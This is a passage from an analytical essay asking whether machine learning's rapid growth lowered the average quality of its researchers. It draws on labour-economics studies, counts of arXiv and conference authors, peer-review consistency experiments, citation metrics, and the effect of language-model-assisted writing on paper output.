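The test scores also have limitations. They cover only men, so they would miss any change in the ability of women who started PhDs. The records also begin in 1995. Someone who took the test at 18 that year was about 25 in 2002, so most PhD students with scores in the early years must have started young or taken the test late. If people who start young tend to score higher, the average could have fallen afterwards even without an expansion. Akcigit and colleagues did find a break in the trend when the policy began, but they had few years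 of data before it, and their estimate of the earlier trend is imprecise.

In machine learning, places and pay rose together, so the field resembles a mixture of the policies in the table. Denmark is probably a better guide to universities that receive money for more PhD students than to companies that compete for experienced researchers. Machine learning also recruits worldwide, which gives it a larger pool than a small country's PhD programs have. But its headcount has far more than doubled, and we cannot infer from the Danish data what happens to average ability beyond a doubling.

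### Entrants to French information technology

The technology boom of the late 1990s was more like the recent one in AI, because companies drew people in with high pay. *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (Hombert and Matray, 2019) uses French payroll records from 1994 to 2015 to study skilled workers, mainly managers and professionals. The share of new skilled workers who started in information and communication technology rose from 17% to 31% during the boom and fell back to 19% when it ended. Experienced workers hardly moved between sectors.

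People who started in the sector between 1998 and 2001 at first earned 5% more than similar people who started elsewhere, but by 2015 they earned 6% less. Over fifteen years, they had lost about 18,000 euros in total.

Dilution could explain this result if the boom drew in weaker people whom employers overpaid until it ended. Hombert and Matray tested that explanation with workers who had joined the sector between 1994 and 1996, before the boom. Nobody expected the boom, so it could not have attracted these workers, and their starting pay was similar to that of entrants elsewhere or slightly higher. They also ended up 6% behind. If the boom had attracted weaker people, its own entrants should have done worse than these earlier ones.

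Hombert and Matray also reasoned that weak recruits would mostly lower pay at the bottom of the distribution, but pay grew more slowly at every level. This is less convincing evidence against a decline in recruit quality, since a boom could also attract people who are slightly less able at every level.

People who entered after the boom, between 2003 and 2005, started slightly behind and then caught up. Weak demand for technology workers would have held them back too, so it cannot explain why the earlier entrants fell behind. Hombert and Matray conclude that what people learned during the boom lost its value. Only boom entrants in scientific and technical jobs fell behind, not managers in the same sector, and the loss was larger in firms with more technical staff. Almost all of the relative decline happened while people stayed in the same jobs, so job loss explains little of it.

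The study therefore isolates the effect of skills becoming obsolete, and it finds no sign of declining ability even though the share of entrants choosing the sector rose from 17% to 31%. Under strict sorting by ability, with a Pareto distribution and α = 2, that increase would cut average ability by about 26%. A fall that large should have been visible even if pay reflects ability only loosely. Sorting into technology was probably weak, or higher pay attracted enough able people to make up for it.

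Obsolescence differs from quality dilution because it affects people already in the field, and it can make newcomers look better by comparison. Much of what someone learned in 2015 about building recurrent neural networks for translation lost its value after 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Someone who entered the field in 2019 could skip the older method. In a fast-growing field, a smaller share of researchers trained on old methods, so growth can keep average quality up in this respect.

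France's boom resembles machine learning's in its technology and in how it attracted people, but most of the workers were not researchers. A company can get good work from an ordinary programmer, while a research field may depend much more on a few exceptional people, and average pay is a poor measure of how many of them there are. The records also leave out anyone who moved abroad or worked only in the public sector, so the most successful people could be missing.

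### Economists who entered during recessions

Recessions create nearly the reverse of an expansion in economics PhD programs. Other jobs become scarce and more people apply, but the programs admit about as many students as before, so they can be more selective. In *The Allocation of Talent over the Business Cycle*, Böhm and Watzinger (2015) found that economists who started or finished their PhDs in a recession were significantly more productive in academia.

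They collected data on 13,624 people who earned PhDs at the top 30 American departments between 1955 and 1994, and counted their publications in the first ten years after graduation, weighted by the journals' influence. In an earlier draft, they estimated that assistant professors who applied during a recession that raised unemployment by 2.5 percentage points were 17% more productive than those who applied in an average year. Under strict sorting at α = 2, a field of constant size would need a pool about 37% larger to get the same improvement.

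People who applied in a recession were also more likely to leave academia after their PhDs. In Böhm and Watzinger's version of the Roy model, some of them were good at business too and had chosen a PhD only because business was doing badly, so they left when it recovered. The ones who stayed were still better than those who had entered in a boom.

Compared with people who graduated in an average year, about 3% more of those who graduated in a recession stayed in academia, and they published 14% more on average. The number of academics and their average quality rose together, which is the opposite of dilution. Business paid less, so more good candidates wanted the limited number of jobs at the best universities.

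This is evidence about ability more than training, because program size did not follow the business cycle and students presumably received much the same teaching. Böhm and Watzinger write in LSE's *Stable sectors may benefit from recessions by recruiting more talented workers* (2014) that the gap between cohorts widens steadily over 15 years, which they take as a sign of permanent differences in talent. That is plausible, but early success also brings better jobs, more research time and stronger co-authors, so a small initial advantage could grow even if talents were equal.

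The study suggests that different machine-learning employers could see opposite effects. When AI companies pay far more than universities, academic groups are in the position of an economics department during a boom, and may lose their most able applicants and graduates to the companies. The average quality of academic researchers could fall while the field's overall average rises, so data on universities alone could be misleading.

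### How well admission rankings predict research

Choosing from more applicants improves quality only if admissions committees can tell who will be good at research. In *Will The University Endowment Tax Slow Scientific Progress?*, Angrist, Diederichs and Ellison (2026) found that the rankings made by MIT's economics admissions committee strongly predicted applicants' long-run research success. Almost everyone who applies to such a program is already a strong student, so the committee could distinguish between people within a fairly narrow range. Predictive rankings make ability dilution more likely, because a program that already admits the top-ranked applicants has to go further down the list to grow.

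Training may explain some of the rankings' predictive power. Angrist and colleagues controlled for both the rankings and the other schools people had applied to. Graduates of eight elite schools still produced 60% to 75% more publications, adjusted for impact, than comparable graduates of other American schools. The eight schools differed little from one another. Neither connections with journal editors nor the quality of fellow students seemed to explain the advantage.

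If training at elite programs does make researchers more productive, growth can lower average quality even when newcomers are as able as incumbents. Suppose elite programs train half of a field's researchers, and these people produce two thirds more than equally able people trained elsewhere. If the field then grows tenfold, with all the growth outside the elite programs, the elite share falls from 50% to 5% and output per researcher falls by a little more than a fifth.

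The estimate could still be too high if MIT's committee missed something that other elite schools noticed. Selecting students is also easier in economics than in a new field, because applicants have taken similar courses and their referees have seen many earlier students succeed or fail. Few referees had that experience in the early years of a boom in machine learning. Company laboratories also train people, including some without PhDs, so elite universities might not limit the supply of good training as they do in economics. The MIT study is better evidence that committees can recognize ability and that training matters than it is evidence that either effect is the same size in machine learning.

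### Crowded universities in Italy

An expansion can also worsen the training of people who would have entered anyway. Until 1961, Italian universities admitted only graduates of academic high schools to most science and engineering degrees. A law passed that year opened these degrees to graduates of industrial technical schools. Universities limited the number of technical-school graduates at first, and first-year enrollment rose from 12,222 in 1960 to 16,643 in 1964. They removed the limits in 1965, and by 1968 enrollment had reached 38,627.

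For *The Indirect Effects of Educational Expansions* (2016), Bianchi collected the records of 27,236 people who finished high school in Milan between 1958 and 1968. To separate learning from changes in who enrolled, Bianchi looked at the university grades of students from academic high schools, who could have entered before the reform, and compared courses within the same degree. Enrollment rose similarly in all of these courses, but some could hire few teaching assistants and became much more crowded than others. Most examinations were oral and professors did not grade on a curve, so more competition would not automatically lower a student's grade.

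During the first phase, the average course gained about three students per teacher, and crowding lowered grades by only 0.004 standard deviations. After universities removed the limits, the ratio rose by about 39 students per teacher and grades fell by 0.091 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 46th percentile. The loss per extra student was about twice as large in the second phase.

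Less-prepared classmates also lowered grades in courses on subjects that technical schools had not taught, by 0.076 standard deviations in the first phase and 0.165 in the second. In the published version, Bianchi (2020) adds that learning improved in courses where the new students raised the average level of preparation.

Some academic-track students seem to have responded by choosing degrees that remained closed to technical students, such as medicine or law. If the best ones left, grades would have fallen even without a decline in teaching. Bianchi therefore looked only at students who were unlikely to have changed their choice of degree, and still found larger losses in the more crowded courses.

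Tax records from 2005, when these people were between 56 and 67, suggest that the damage lasted. Academic-track students who finished high school between 1965 and 1968 gained less income from a science degree than earlier cohorts had. Bianchi attributes about three quarters of the loss to poorer learning and suggests that competition for jobs may account for the rest, though this split depends on a simple model. Gaining access raised the average income of technical students who finished high school between 1961 and 1964. Average income did not rise further for those who finished between 1965 and 1968, although many more of them earned degrees.

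The Italian evidence is about training, since it covers people whose admission did not depend on the reform. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is a supervisor who once had three PhD students and now has ten. Lectures and code can reach any number of people online, so crowding in basic courses should matter less than it did in Milan in the 1960s. Supervision is harder to expand, because a supervisor has to read each student's drafts and discuss failed experiments. Companies most want to hire the people best able to supervise, so a boom can reduce the number of supervisors while the number of students rises.

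## Who entered machine learning during the boom

Published counts of machine-learning researchers imply that the field has grown by anywhere from less than 10% to more than 100% a year since 2012. The rate depends mostly on who is counted as a researcher.

### Counting researchers

The broadest counts of researchers include everyone named on a paper. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) counted this way in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, using computer-science papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, usually before formal publication. Their figures imply that the number of authors in eight AI-related categories grew about 46-fold between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. This method gives equal weight to someone who led three papers in a year and a doctor who supplied scans for one.

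Part of this growth comes from people who were already doing research and started posting it on arXiv. In DBLP, an index of formally published computer-science papers, the number of authors doubled between 2010–2012 and 2021–2023, growing by about 7% a year. The number of computer-science authors on arXiv grew by about 23% a year.

We can roughly correct for the spread of arXiv by comparing AI authors with computer-science authors. On arXiv, the number of AI authors grew about 9.5% a year faster than the number of computer-science authors. In DBLP, the number of computer-science authors grew 7% a year. If AI researchers took up arXiv at the same pace as other computer scientists, the two rates combine to give growth of about 17% a year in the true number of AI researchers, or between sevenfold and eightfold from 2011 to 2024. If AI researchers took up arXiv faster, as seems likely, 17% is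 too high.

Li and colleagues found that 25 times as many people submitted papers to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025 as in 2017. But ICLR only began in 2013 and has since become one of the field's three leading conferences, so the increase includes people who had previously submitted elsewhere. Counting people across many conferences reduces this problem. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarizes research that Yoan Mantha of Element AI presented, which found 22,400 people publishing at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018, 36% more than in 2015.

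Conference attendance is a looser measure of how many people do research. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026) includes both online and in-person attendees. Many conferences have added online attendance in recent years, so the total can rise even if the number of researchers doesn't.

Some databases show very steep growth because they cover the early years poorly. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has 194 authors in 2000 and nearly 54,000 in 2019, but the 194 come from only 91 papers, far fewer than the field produced that year. The problem with cumulative totals is that they include the many people who posted one paper and never returned. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), for example, uses data on 223,703 people who wrote machine-learning papers on arXiv from 1993 to 2021. Of the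 people who posted a computer-science paper on arXiv in 2021, 56% posted none in 2025.

A PhD is a much stricter standard for counting entrants. According to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers the United States and Canada, computer-science doctorates at a fixed group of departments rose by 51% between 2020 and 2025, to 1,351. Only some of these graduates work on machine learning; Inside Higher Ed reported that 28% of computing doctorates in one earlier survey year were in AI or machine learning. PhD graduates are also a small share of entrants. All the departments in the 2025 survey awarded 2,198 computing doctorates, while about 131,000 people worldwide posted their first computer-science paper on arXiv that year.

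The number of staff grew fastest at companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of 100% to 200% a year for the leading AI companies. Those staff counts include people who do no research, such as sales staff. A researcher who moves from a university to a company also raises the company's count without adding anyone to the field.

| Who counts | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Authors in AI categories on arXiv | 2010–12 to 2023–25 | 34% |
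| The same, corrected for wider use of arXiv | 2010–12 to 2023–25 | about 17% |
| Authors of all formal computer-science papers | 2010–12 to 2021–23 | 7% |
| Authors submitting to ICLR | 2017 to 2025 | 50% |
| Authors at 21 AI conferences | 2015 to 2018 | 11% |
| New computer-science PhDs, North America | 2020 to 2025 | 9% |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2023 to 2025 | 100–200% |

The corrected figure of 17% is probably the best guide to the number of people doing machine-learning research, though it could easily be wrong by several percentage points. Counting company staff may be better for studying progress in the most advanced systems, which a few companies build.

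### Where the entrants came from

Roughly three-quarters of the people who started posting computer-science papers on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had published before, according to Li and colleagues, who matched them to outside publication records. The largest group had already published in computer science.

However, a growing share of entrants had never published in computer science. Between 2010 and 2024, the yearly number of entrants who had already published in computer science grew about sevenfold. The number who had published only in other fields grew 20-fold, and the number with no earlier publications grew 21-fold.

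Physicists and mathematicians made up a small share of the people who entered machine learning from other fields. Of the 26,104 people who came from outside computer science in 2024, about 40% had published mainly in life sciences and medicine, and 35% in engineering. Physics and astronomy supplied 8%, or about 2,200 people, and mathematics 3%, or about 800. Many of the doctors and biologists were probably applying machine learning to their own subject without intending to change fields, so physicists and mathematicians may be a larger share of those who did change.

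Well-prepared newcomers may also be more common in companies. *AI and the Research-Education Environment of Physics* (2026) describes a significant trend of AI companies hiring people with physics PhDs, and argues that physics trains people to model complex systems of any kind. If that is right, some of these recruits arrive with much of the preparation they need, even though they have never published in machine learning.

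Software engineers are harder to trace. An engineer who joins an AI company and publishes a first paper looks the same in publication records as a student who publishes one. Engineers who are never listed as authors are missing from the author counts, however much they contribute to their company's research.

Many entrants moved between countries to study or work. In the Computing Research Association's 2025 survey, at least 64% of new computer-science PhD students were nonresidents. Among new computing PhDs from American universities, 93% of those with a known location took their first job in the United States. In Mantha's data for 2018, about a third of conference authors worked for an employer outside the country where they had earned their PhD.

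International recruitment enlarges the pool of researchers for American universities and companies, but it adds less to the field worldwide. A student who leaves Beijing for Boston adds one researcher to the American total, but might have become a researcher in China anyway. The field as a whole gains only if the move gives the student better training or colleagues, or if the student would not otherwise have gone into research.

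### Did the standard of entrants fall?

The case for dilution starts with newcomers. About 43% of the people who posted computer-science papers on arXiv in 2025 were doing so for the first time, and the fastest-growing group of entrants had no publications at all. Nobody selects these authors the way a university selects its students. But arXiv tightened its rules in January 2026 to require both an institutional email address and previous authorship in the subject area. People who lack either need a personal endorsement from an established author.

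Computer-science PhD students also have fewer professors to supervise them, at least in North America. Enrollment in PhD programs rose by 25% between 2020 and 2025. In the last of those years it rose by 5%, while the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6%, associate professors by 1.1% and full professors by 5.4%. If the figures cover similar departments, the number of students per professor rose by between 6% and 12% that year.

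Professors did not have especially many students to begin with, though. The median program awards about 0.45 doctorates a year per tenure-track professor. If a PhD takes six years, that is between two and three students per professor. Professors of machine learning may have many more, since AI is the most popular specialty.

About 91% of people who first published in computer science between 2010 and 2022 did so with a co-author who had published in the field before. Li and colleagues found that 71% of those with an experienced co-author published again within three years, compared with 52% of those who started in a team made up entirely of newcomers. Better supervision may not explain the gap, because promising students find experienced co-authors more easily. A co-author also counts as experienced after only one earlier paper, so a second-year student can qualify.

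The argument that entrants have improved is that the best-known routes into the field have become more selective. At a fixed group of North American departments, applications to computing PhD programs rose 78%, from 19,913 in 2022 to 35,490 in 2025. The number of new computer-science PhD students at these departments fell from a peak of 1,714 in 2021 to 1,446 in 2025. Across all the departments in the survey, there was about one offer for every eight applications in 2025. The true rate was probably a little lower, because more departments reported offers than applications.

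Suppose the number of applicants rose by 78%, the number of places stayed constant, and programs admitted only the ablest applicants. If ability follows a Pareto distribution with α = 2, the average new student would be about a third more able. The gain would be smaller if the field's popularity attracted applicants with little aptitude for it.

The data also count applications instead of people. If each person applied to ten departments, the 47,267 applications in the 2025 survey came from about 4,700 people competing for 3,140 places, and two in three got in somewhere. If each person applied to five, one in three did. Applications could also have risen by 80% with no increase in applicants, if the average person went from sending five to sending nine. Without the number of distinct applicants, nobody can tell how much more selective these programs have become.

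The share of new American computing PhDs hired by companies barely changed during the boom, from about 60% in 2020 to 55% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. It should have risen if companies were drawing new researchers away from universities. Companies may still have hired more of the best graduates, since these figures don't measure quality.

North American PhD programs probably did not lower their standards, because applications rose while the number of places did not. But the much larger group of people who post papers probably includes more weak researchers than it did in 2012, since most of its growth happened where nobody limits entry. The field could therefore have gained strong researchers even as the average quality of its researchers fell.

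None of these sources measures how able people were before they entered the field, and none has anything comparable to the Danish military's test scores. Li and colleagues have publication histories, which reflect training and opportunity as well as ability. The Computing Research Association reports no grades, test scores or admission rankings for PhD applicants. Average test scores by intended major would be a poor substitute, because most people who plan to study computing never do machine-learning research. Staff counts don't show how many people applied to AI companies or how well those hired did.

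### How experienced the field is

Researchers' mix of experience is easier to estimate than their ability. It depends on how fast the field grows and how quickly people leave. About 156,000 people posted computer-science papers on arXiv in 2021. Of those who posted in 2025, about 105,000 had first posted in 2021 or earlier, including some who had returned after a gap. That is a net loss of about 10% a year.

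With the field growing 17% a year and losing 10% of its researchers each year, about 54% of machine-learning researchers have been in it for less than three years. If these newcomers get half as much done as everyone else, average quality is about 27% lower than it would be without them.

This estimate probably exaggerates the loss, because many people who are new to the field have done research elsewhere. At the uncorrected arXiv growth rate of 34%, 69% of authors would be in their first three years on the platform. If three-quarters of them had published before, only about 17% of all authors would be recent entrants who were new to research, and the loss would be about 9%. Experienced researchers from other fields still have a lot to learn about machine learning, so the true figure is probably between 9% and the earlier estimate.

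Inexperience has probably done little to slow the growth of research input. The number of computer-science authors on arXiv grew by 19% a year between 2021 and 2025, slightly slower than its long-run rate of 23%, so the average author has probably not become less experienced. AI companies are the likely exception, since they have grown much faster.

Experience may also be less useful after a field changes its methods. In 2012 a program called AlexNet recognized images far more accurately than its rivals, and machine learning turned to deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao and Li (2025) studied how established researchers coped, following 5,359 people who had published between 2003 and 2012 at NeurIPS or ICML, then the two leading machine-learning conferences.

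For each year up to 2022, Bao and Li measured how similar a researcher's new papers were to their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also ranked each paper by citations among papers at the same conference that year. They compared each researcher with themselves in other years, controlling for previous results and co-authors.

Before 2013, staying close to earlier work made almost no difference to citation rank. Afterwards, each additional 10 points of similarity was associated with a rank about 1.8 percentile points lower. The largest gains went to researchers whose new work overlapped with their old work by 25% to 50%, not to those who changed direction completely, which suggests that some of what they knew was still useful. The most prolific researchers changed direction least.

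The effect is modest. A researcher whose work was 30 points more similar than before would drop about five places in a hundred. The measure requires papers from at least two years, so only about half of the original group entered the main analysis. The analysis leaves out anyone whose skills became so outdated that they stopped publishing at these conferences, which could hide a larger loss. On the other hand, citations follow fashion, and switching to deep learning could earn a researcher more of them without improving the work.

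The study compares established researchers with one another and with their own past, so it cannot show whether newcomers outperformed them. Bao and Li found no strong evidence that citation rank fell with the number of years since a researcher's first publication. *Scientists disrupt less but more persistently with career aging* covers science in general. It found that older scientists were less likely to write disruptive papers, meaning papers that turn later research away from earlier work, but the disruption from those they did write lasted longer.

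*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill et al., 2025) found that scientists' and inventors' work has less impact the further it moves from what they did before. If this applies to machine learning, a biologist or physicist who enters the field will at first do less influential work there than their earlier record would suggest.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer of the study objected that the rewards of changing direction may take longer to arrive and that journals' preferences may have shifted over time. The reviewer also thought the study paid too little attention to the benefits of changing direction, and questioned its use of journals instead of fields to measure how far people had moved.

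The penalty is compatible with Bao and Li's results, because in both cases a complete change of direction is not the best choice. It does not mean that people who change fields lower the average of the field they join. Suppose a physicist with the same preparation as the average machine-learning researcher would be 1.5 times as productive, but loses 20% by changing fields. The physicist still produces 1.2 times the average. Someone who would have matched the average produces 0.8 times the average after the same penalty.

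### The fall in computing enrollment

In the United States, the boom in students entering computer science has reversed. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows that enrollment in computer and information science fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programs. In the departments that the Computing Research Association tracks, the number of new computer-science students had already fallen in 2025, by 12.9% at bachelor's level, 10.3% at master's level and 15% at doctoral level.

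Some of the decline in graduate programs extends beyond computing. Quinn (2026) reports in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* that the number of new full-time graduate students in American science, engineering and health programs fell by about a tenth between 2024 and 2025. But undergraduates seem to be turning away from computing in particular. Their enrollment in health subjects at four-year colleges rose by 6.2% in autumn 2026, while their enrollment in computing fell by twice that.

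The effect on average quality depends on why people stay away from computing. If those with the least aptitude give up first, the average student gets better. A weak job market could also push able graduates toward PhDs, as recessions did in economics. PhD applications in 2025 were still well above their 2022 level. But the Computing Research Association lists visa and immigration problems among the likely causes of the fall in master's enrollment. Such problems can keep out excellent students as easily as mediocre ones, and most new computer-science PhD students are foreign.

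Smaller student intakes will take years to affect research. Someone who starts a bachelor's degree in 2026 and goes on to a PhD will finish in the mid-2030s. Departments awarded a record number of computer-science doctorates in 2025 because they had admitted so many students between 2020 and 2022. When the smaller intakes reach the research workforce, it will grow more slowly unless people from other countries and professions make up the difference, and its average experience will rise.

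## What machine-learning papers show about average quality

Nobody has measured the ability of the people who joined machine learning, but many of them have written papers that reviewers have scored and later authors have cited or ignored. If newcomers were much less able than the people already in the field, there should be some sign of it in these scores and citations. However, it is difficult to infer the average researcher's ability from the quality of the average paper.

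### From papers to people

Research per head is the number of papers per head times the average value of a paper. Papers per head is the average number of papers with each person's name on them, divided by the average number of authors per paper.

Suppose the average person goes from appearing on two papers a year with four authors each to six papers a year with six authors each. Output per person then rises from half a paper a year to one. If the average paper is now worth half as much, the amount of research per person has not changed.

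Evidence of dilution would be a fall in research per head caused by newcomers. Their work would have to be worse than incumbents' work was at the same career stage, judged by a fixed standard. Papers rarely allow this comparison, because most newcomers' first papers are partly the work of an experienced co-author.

Citations are not a fixed standard either, because they rise and fall with a field's growth rate. If every paper cites 30 papers from the year before, each paper receives 45 citations on average when the field grows by 50% a year, and 36 when it grows by 20%. A slowdown from 50% to 20% would therefore cut citations per paper by a fifth, even if the quality of the work stayed the same.

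### Submissions and acceptance rates

Submissions to the three leading machine-learning conferences have grown very fast, and ICML (2026) received twice as many as a year earlier.

| Conference | Year | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2021 | 9,122 | 2,334 | 25.6% |
| NeurIPS | 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICML | 2021 | 5,513 | 1,184 | 21.5% |
| ICML | 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
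| ICML | 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |
| ICLR | 2023 | 4,955 | 1,575 | 31.8% |
| ICLR | 2025 | 11,672 | 3,704 | 31.7% |
| ICLR | 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |

The NeurIPS organizers published the 2021 figures in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) and the 2025 figures in *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025). ICLR (2026) published its own latest figures. The earlier ICML and ICLR figures come from two forum threads: *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, which quotes ICML's e-mail to authors, and *Record-Breaking Submissions*, in a post by the user root (2025).

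The quality of accepted papers can fall while the acceptance rate holds steady, because organizers decide roughly how many papers to take. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers and accepts the 2,500 that meet its standard. The next year it receives 20,000, of which 3,000 meet the same standard. If it still accepts a quarter, it takes 5,000 papers, including 2,000 that fall below the standard.

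Acceptance rates do not clearly show that the additional papers are weaker. Between 2025 and 2026, ICLR gained 7,853 submissions and 1,651 acceptances, which implies a 21% acceptance rate for the additional papers, compared with 32% for all submissions in 2025. The same calculation for ICML gives 26%, almost exactly its earlier rate. Authors can send a paper that one conference rejects to the next, so the two were probably choosing from similar papers, and the difference may only reflect how many each wanted to accept. The rate also depends on which papers are counted. ICLR's 27.4% rate for 2026 includes 5,042 papers that authors withdrew, and it accepted 39% of the papers it decided on.

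### How much of a verdict is chance

In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees and compared their decisions.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
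| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

If NeurIPS had reviewed its submissions again, about half of the accepted papers would have been different. Committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, some papers went to two sets of committees. One set chose 29 of them for talks or "spotlights" and the other chose 25, with only three in common. If a few papers account for most of the progress, reviewers' decisions are a poor way to count those papers.

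Cortes and Lawrence, who organized the 2014 experiment, used a simulation in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) to trace the inconsistency to reviewers' subjective tastes, so careless reviewing is not the whole explanation. When Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed authors in 2021, co-authors also disagreed about which of their joint papers was better about a third of the time. NeurIPS does not seem to be unusual, since simulated three-person committees in *The Review Lottery* (2026), a study of ICLR, disagreed about as often as the real committees in the 2021 experiment.

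Chance affects averages much less than it affects single papers' scores. With 1,000 papers from each of two years, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.1 standard deviations in the average score. Scores are hard to use for tracking quality over time mainly because reviewers compare papers with others of the same period, so the scores might not change even if every submission got worse.

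The experiments do offer some evidence about the reviewers, who are themselves researchers. Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, and by 2021 the conference needed more than 8,000 reviewers. If growth had brought in much worse reviewers, the committees should have disagreed more often, but they didn't. The 2014 sample is small, though, so the true disagreement rate that year could have been from about 19% to 33%. Committees could also agree because their reviewers share the same misconceptions.

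The situation may have worsened since. Before the 2026 conference, ICML's organizers wrote that the number of good reviewers had grown much more slowly than submissions. They also pointed out that noisy scores encourage authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope of lucky reviews, which increases submissions further.

### Citations as conferences grew

Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, made the most direct attempt to test whether growth has lowered the impact of AI papers. They collected 60,406 full-length papers from seven conferences between 2014 and 2024, with about 6.6 million citations. ACL, EMNLP and NAACL specialize in language processing, and AAAI and IJCAI cover AI in general. They included ICLR and NeurIPS, which concentrate on machine learning, but not ICML.

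Their measure, Quality-Quantity Elasticity (QQE), compares the growth of citations, C, with the growth of accepted papers, N:

QQE = (C this year ÷ C last year) ÷ (N this year ÷ N last year)

QQE is the factor by which citations per paper grow, not an elasticity in the usual sense, which would compare percentage changes. If the number of papers doubles and citations triple, QQE is 1.5, and citations per paper have risen by half. Citations per paper fall only when QQE is below 1.

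| Conference | Papers, 2014–2024 | Average yearly growth in papers | Citations per paper | Average QQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL | 4,965 | 22% | 98 | 1.46 |
| EMNLP | 7,106 | 21% | 81 | 2.06 |
| NAACL | 2,540 | 21% | 163 | 2.34 |
| AAAI | 12,786 | 22% | 56 | 1.55 |
| IJCAI | 6,617 | 5% | 37 | 1.77 |
| ICLR | 7,691 | 55% | 230 | 1.61 |
| NeurIPS | 18,701 | 26% | 127 | 1.83 |

Every average is above 1, which Ma and colleagues interpret as a sign that growth has not diluted impact. They also stress that QQE declined over time at every conference. The two results are compatible because if QQE falls from 2 to 1.2, citations per paper are still rising, only more slowly. By the end of the period, AAAI and EMNLP had dropped below 1, while ICLR and NeurIPS had stayed close to 1 for years.

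I would not put much weight on the decline.

The decline in QQE could be an artifact of starting the data in 2014. Suppose C is the number of citations that all of a conference's papers since 2014 receive in a given year. If a conference accepts 1,000 papers every year and each paper earns 10 citations a year, it would receive 10,000 citations in the first year, 20,000 in the second and 30,000 in the third. Its QQE would be 2, then 1.5, then 1.33, with an average of 1.29 over the decade. QQE would therefore stay above 1 and fall every year even though the number of new papers and the citations per paper never change. If C instead covers only citations to the current year's papers, recent papers have had less time to collect them, which also pushes QQE down.

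Ma and colleagues report values of −5.0 for IJCAI in 2016 and −1.2 for ACL in 2024, which the formula cannot produce because it is a ratio of positive numbers.

Within each of nine research areas, QQE also tended to be lower in years with more papers, and the relationship was statistically significant in every area except AI theory. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because any series that rises over a decade will correlate negatively with one that falls.

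Among the conferences compared, IJCAI grew most slowly and has the fewest citations per paper, while ICLR grew fastest and has the most. Fast growth therefore doesn't necessarily make a conference mediocre. But a conference with a good reputation attracts good papers from its rivals, which raises its own average without raising the field's.

### How crowded attention imitates dilution

New papers can have less influence simply because there are so many of them, even if they are as good as earlier ones. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The share of the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

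The most-cited papers also became harder to displace. Chu and Evans compared each field's 50 most-cited papers with the same list a year later. The correlation between the two rankings was about 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. A new paper in a large field was less likely to ever reach the top 0.1% by citations. In 1980, papers that reached it typically took nine years in a small field. In the largest field they took less than a year, so they did not get there by slowly accumulating readers.

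Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. Readers and reviewers with too much to read may judge new work by how it relates to famous papers, which gives authors a reason to stay close to those papers. New ideas may also face so much competition for attention that none of them spreads through the whole field.

When citations become concentrated on a few famous papers, the result can look like dilution. Suppose every paper cites 30 others, and the share of citations that go to the famous papers rises from 10% to 30%. The citations left for other work fall from 27 per paper to 21, or by 22%. If we used citations to measure the quality of new researchers, they would seem to have become much worse.

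Unlike dilution, crowding also affects established researchers. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans followed the same electrical engineers over time and found that they cited the most famous papers more often as their field grew. In a comparison across authors, the field's current size mattered 16 to 30 times more than its size when the author entered. The change in citing habits therefore does not depend on a change in who is in the field.

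But size may not be the main cause, because fields also settle on central papers as they age. When Chu and Evans controlled for the year and the subject, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive top-50 lists by only 0.09, compared with about 0.25 without those controls. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out other explanations.

If crowding stops good ideas from spreading, a larger field gets less from each researcher. But that loss comes from the number of people working at once, so it should be counted in λ, not in average quality.

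### Papers written with language models

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the number of papers has become an even worse guide to the number or quality of researchers. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues at Cornell and Berkeley analyzed 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024. They compared the wording of abstracts from before 2023 with versions rewritten by a language model, and used the differences to detect later authors who had help from a model. They then compared each of these authors' output before and after their first paper with signs of model use with that of similar authors who showed no such signs.

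Authors who adopted language models posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 60% more on SSRN, which covers social science and law. If a researcher posts 36% more papers but does the same amount of research, the average paper contains about 27% less research. That would look like a sharp fall in quality even if the people in the field stayed the same.

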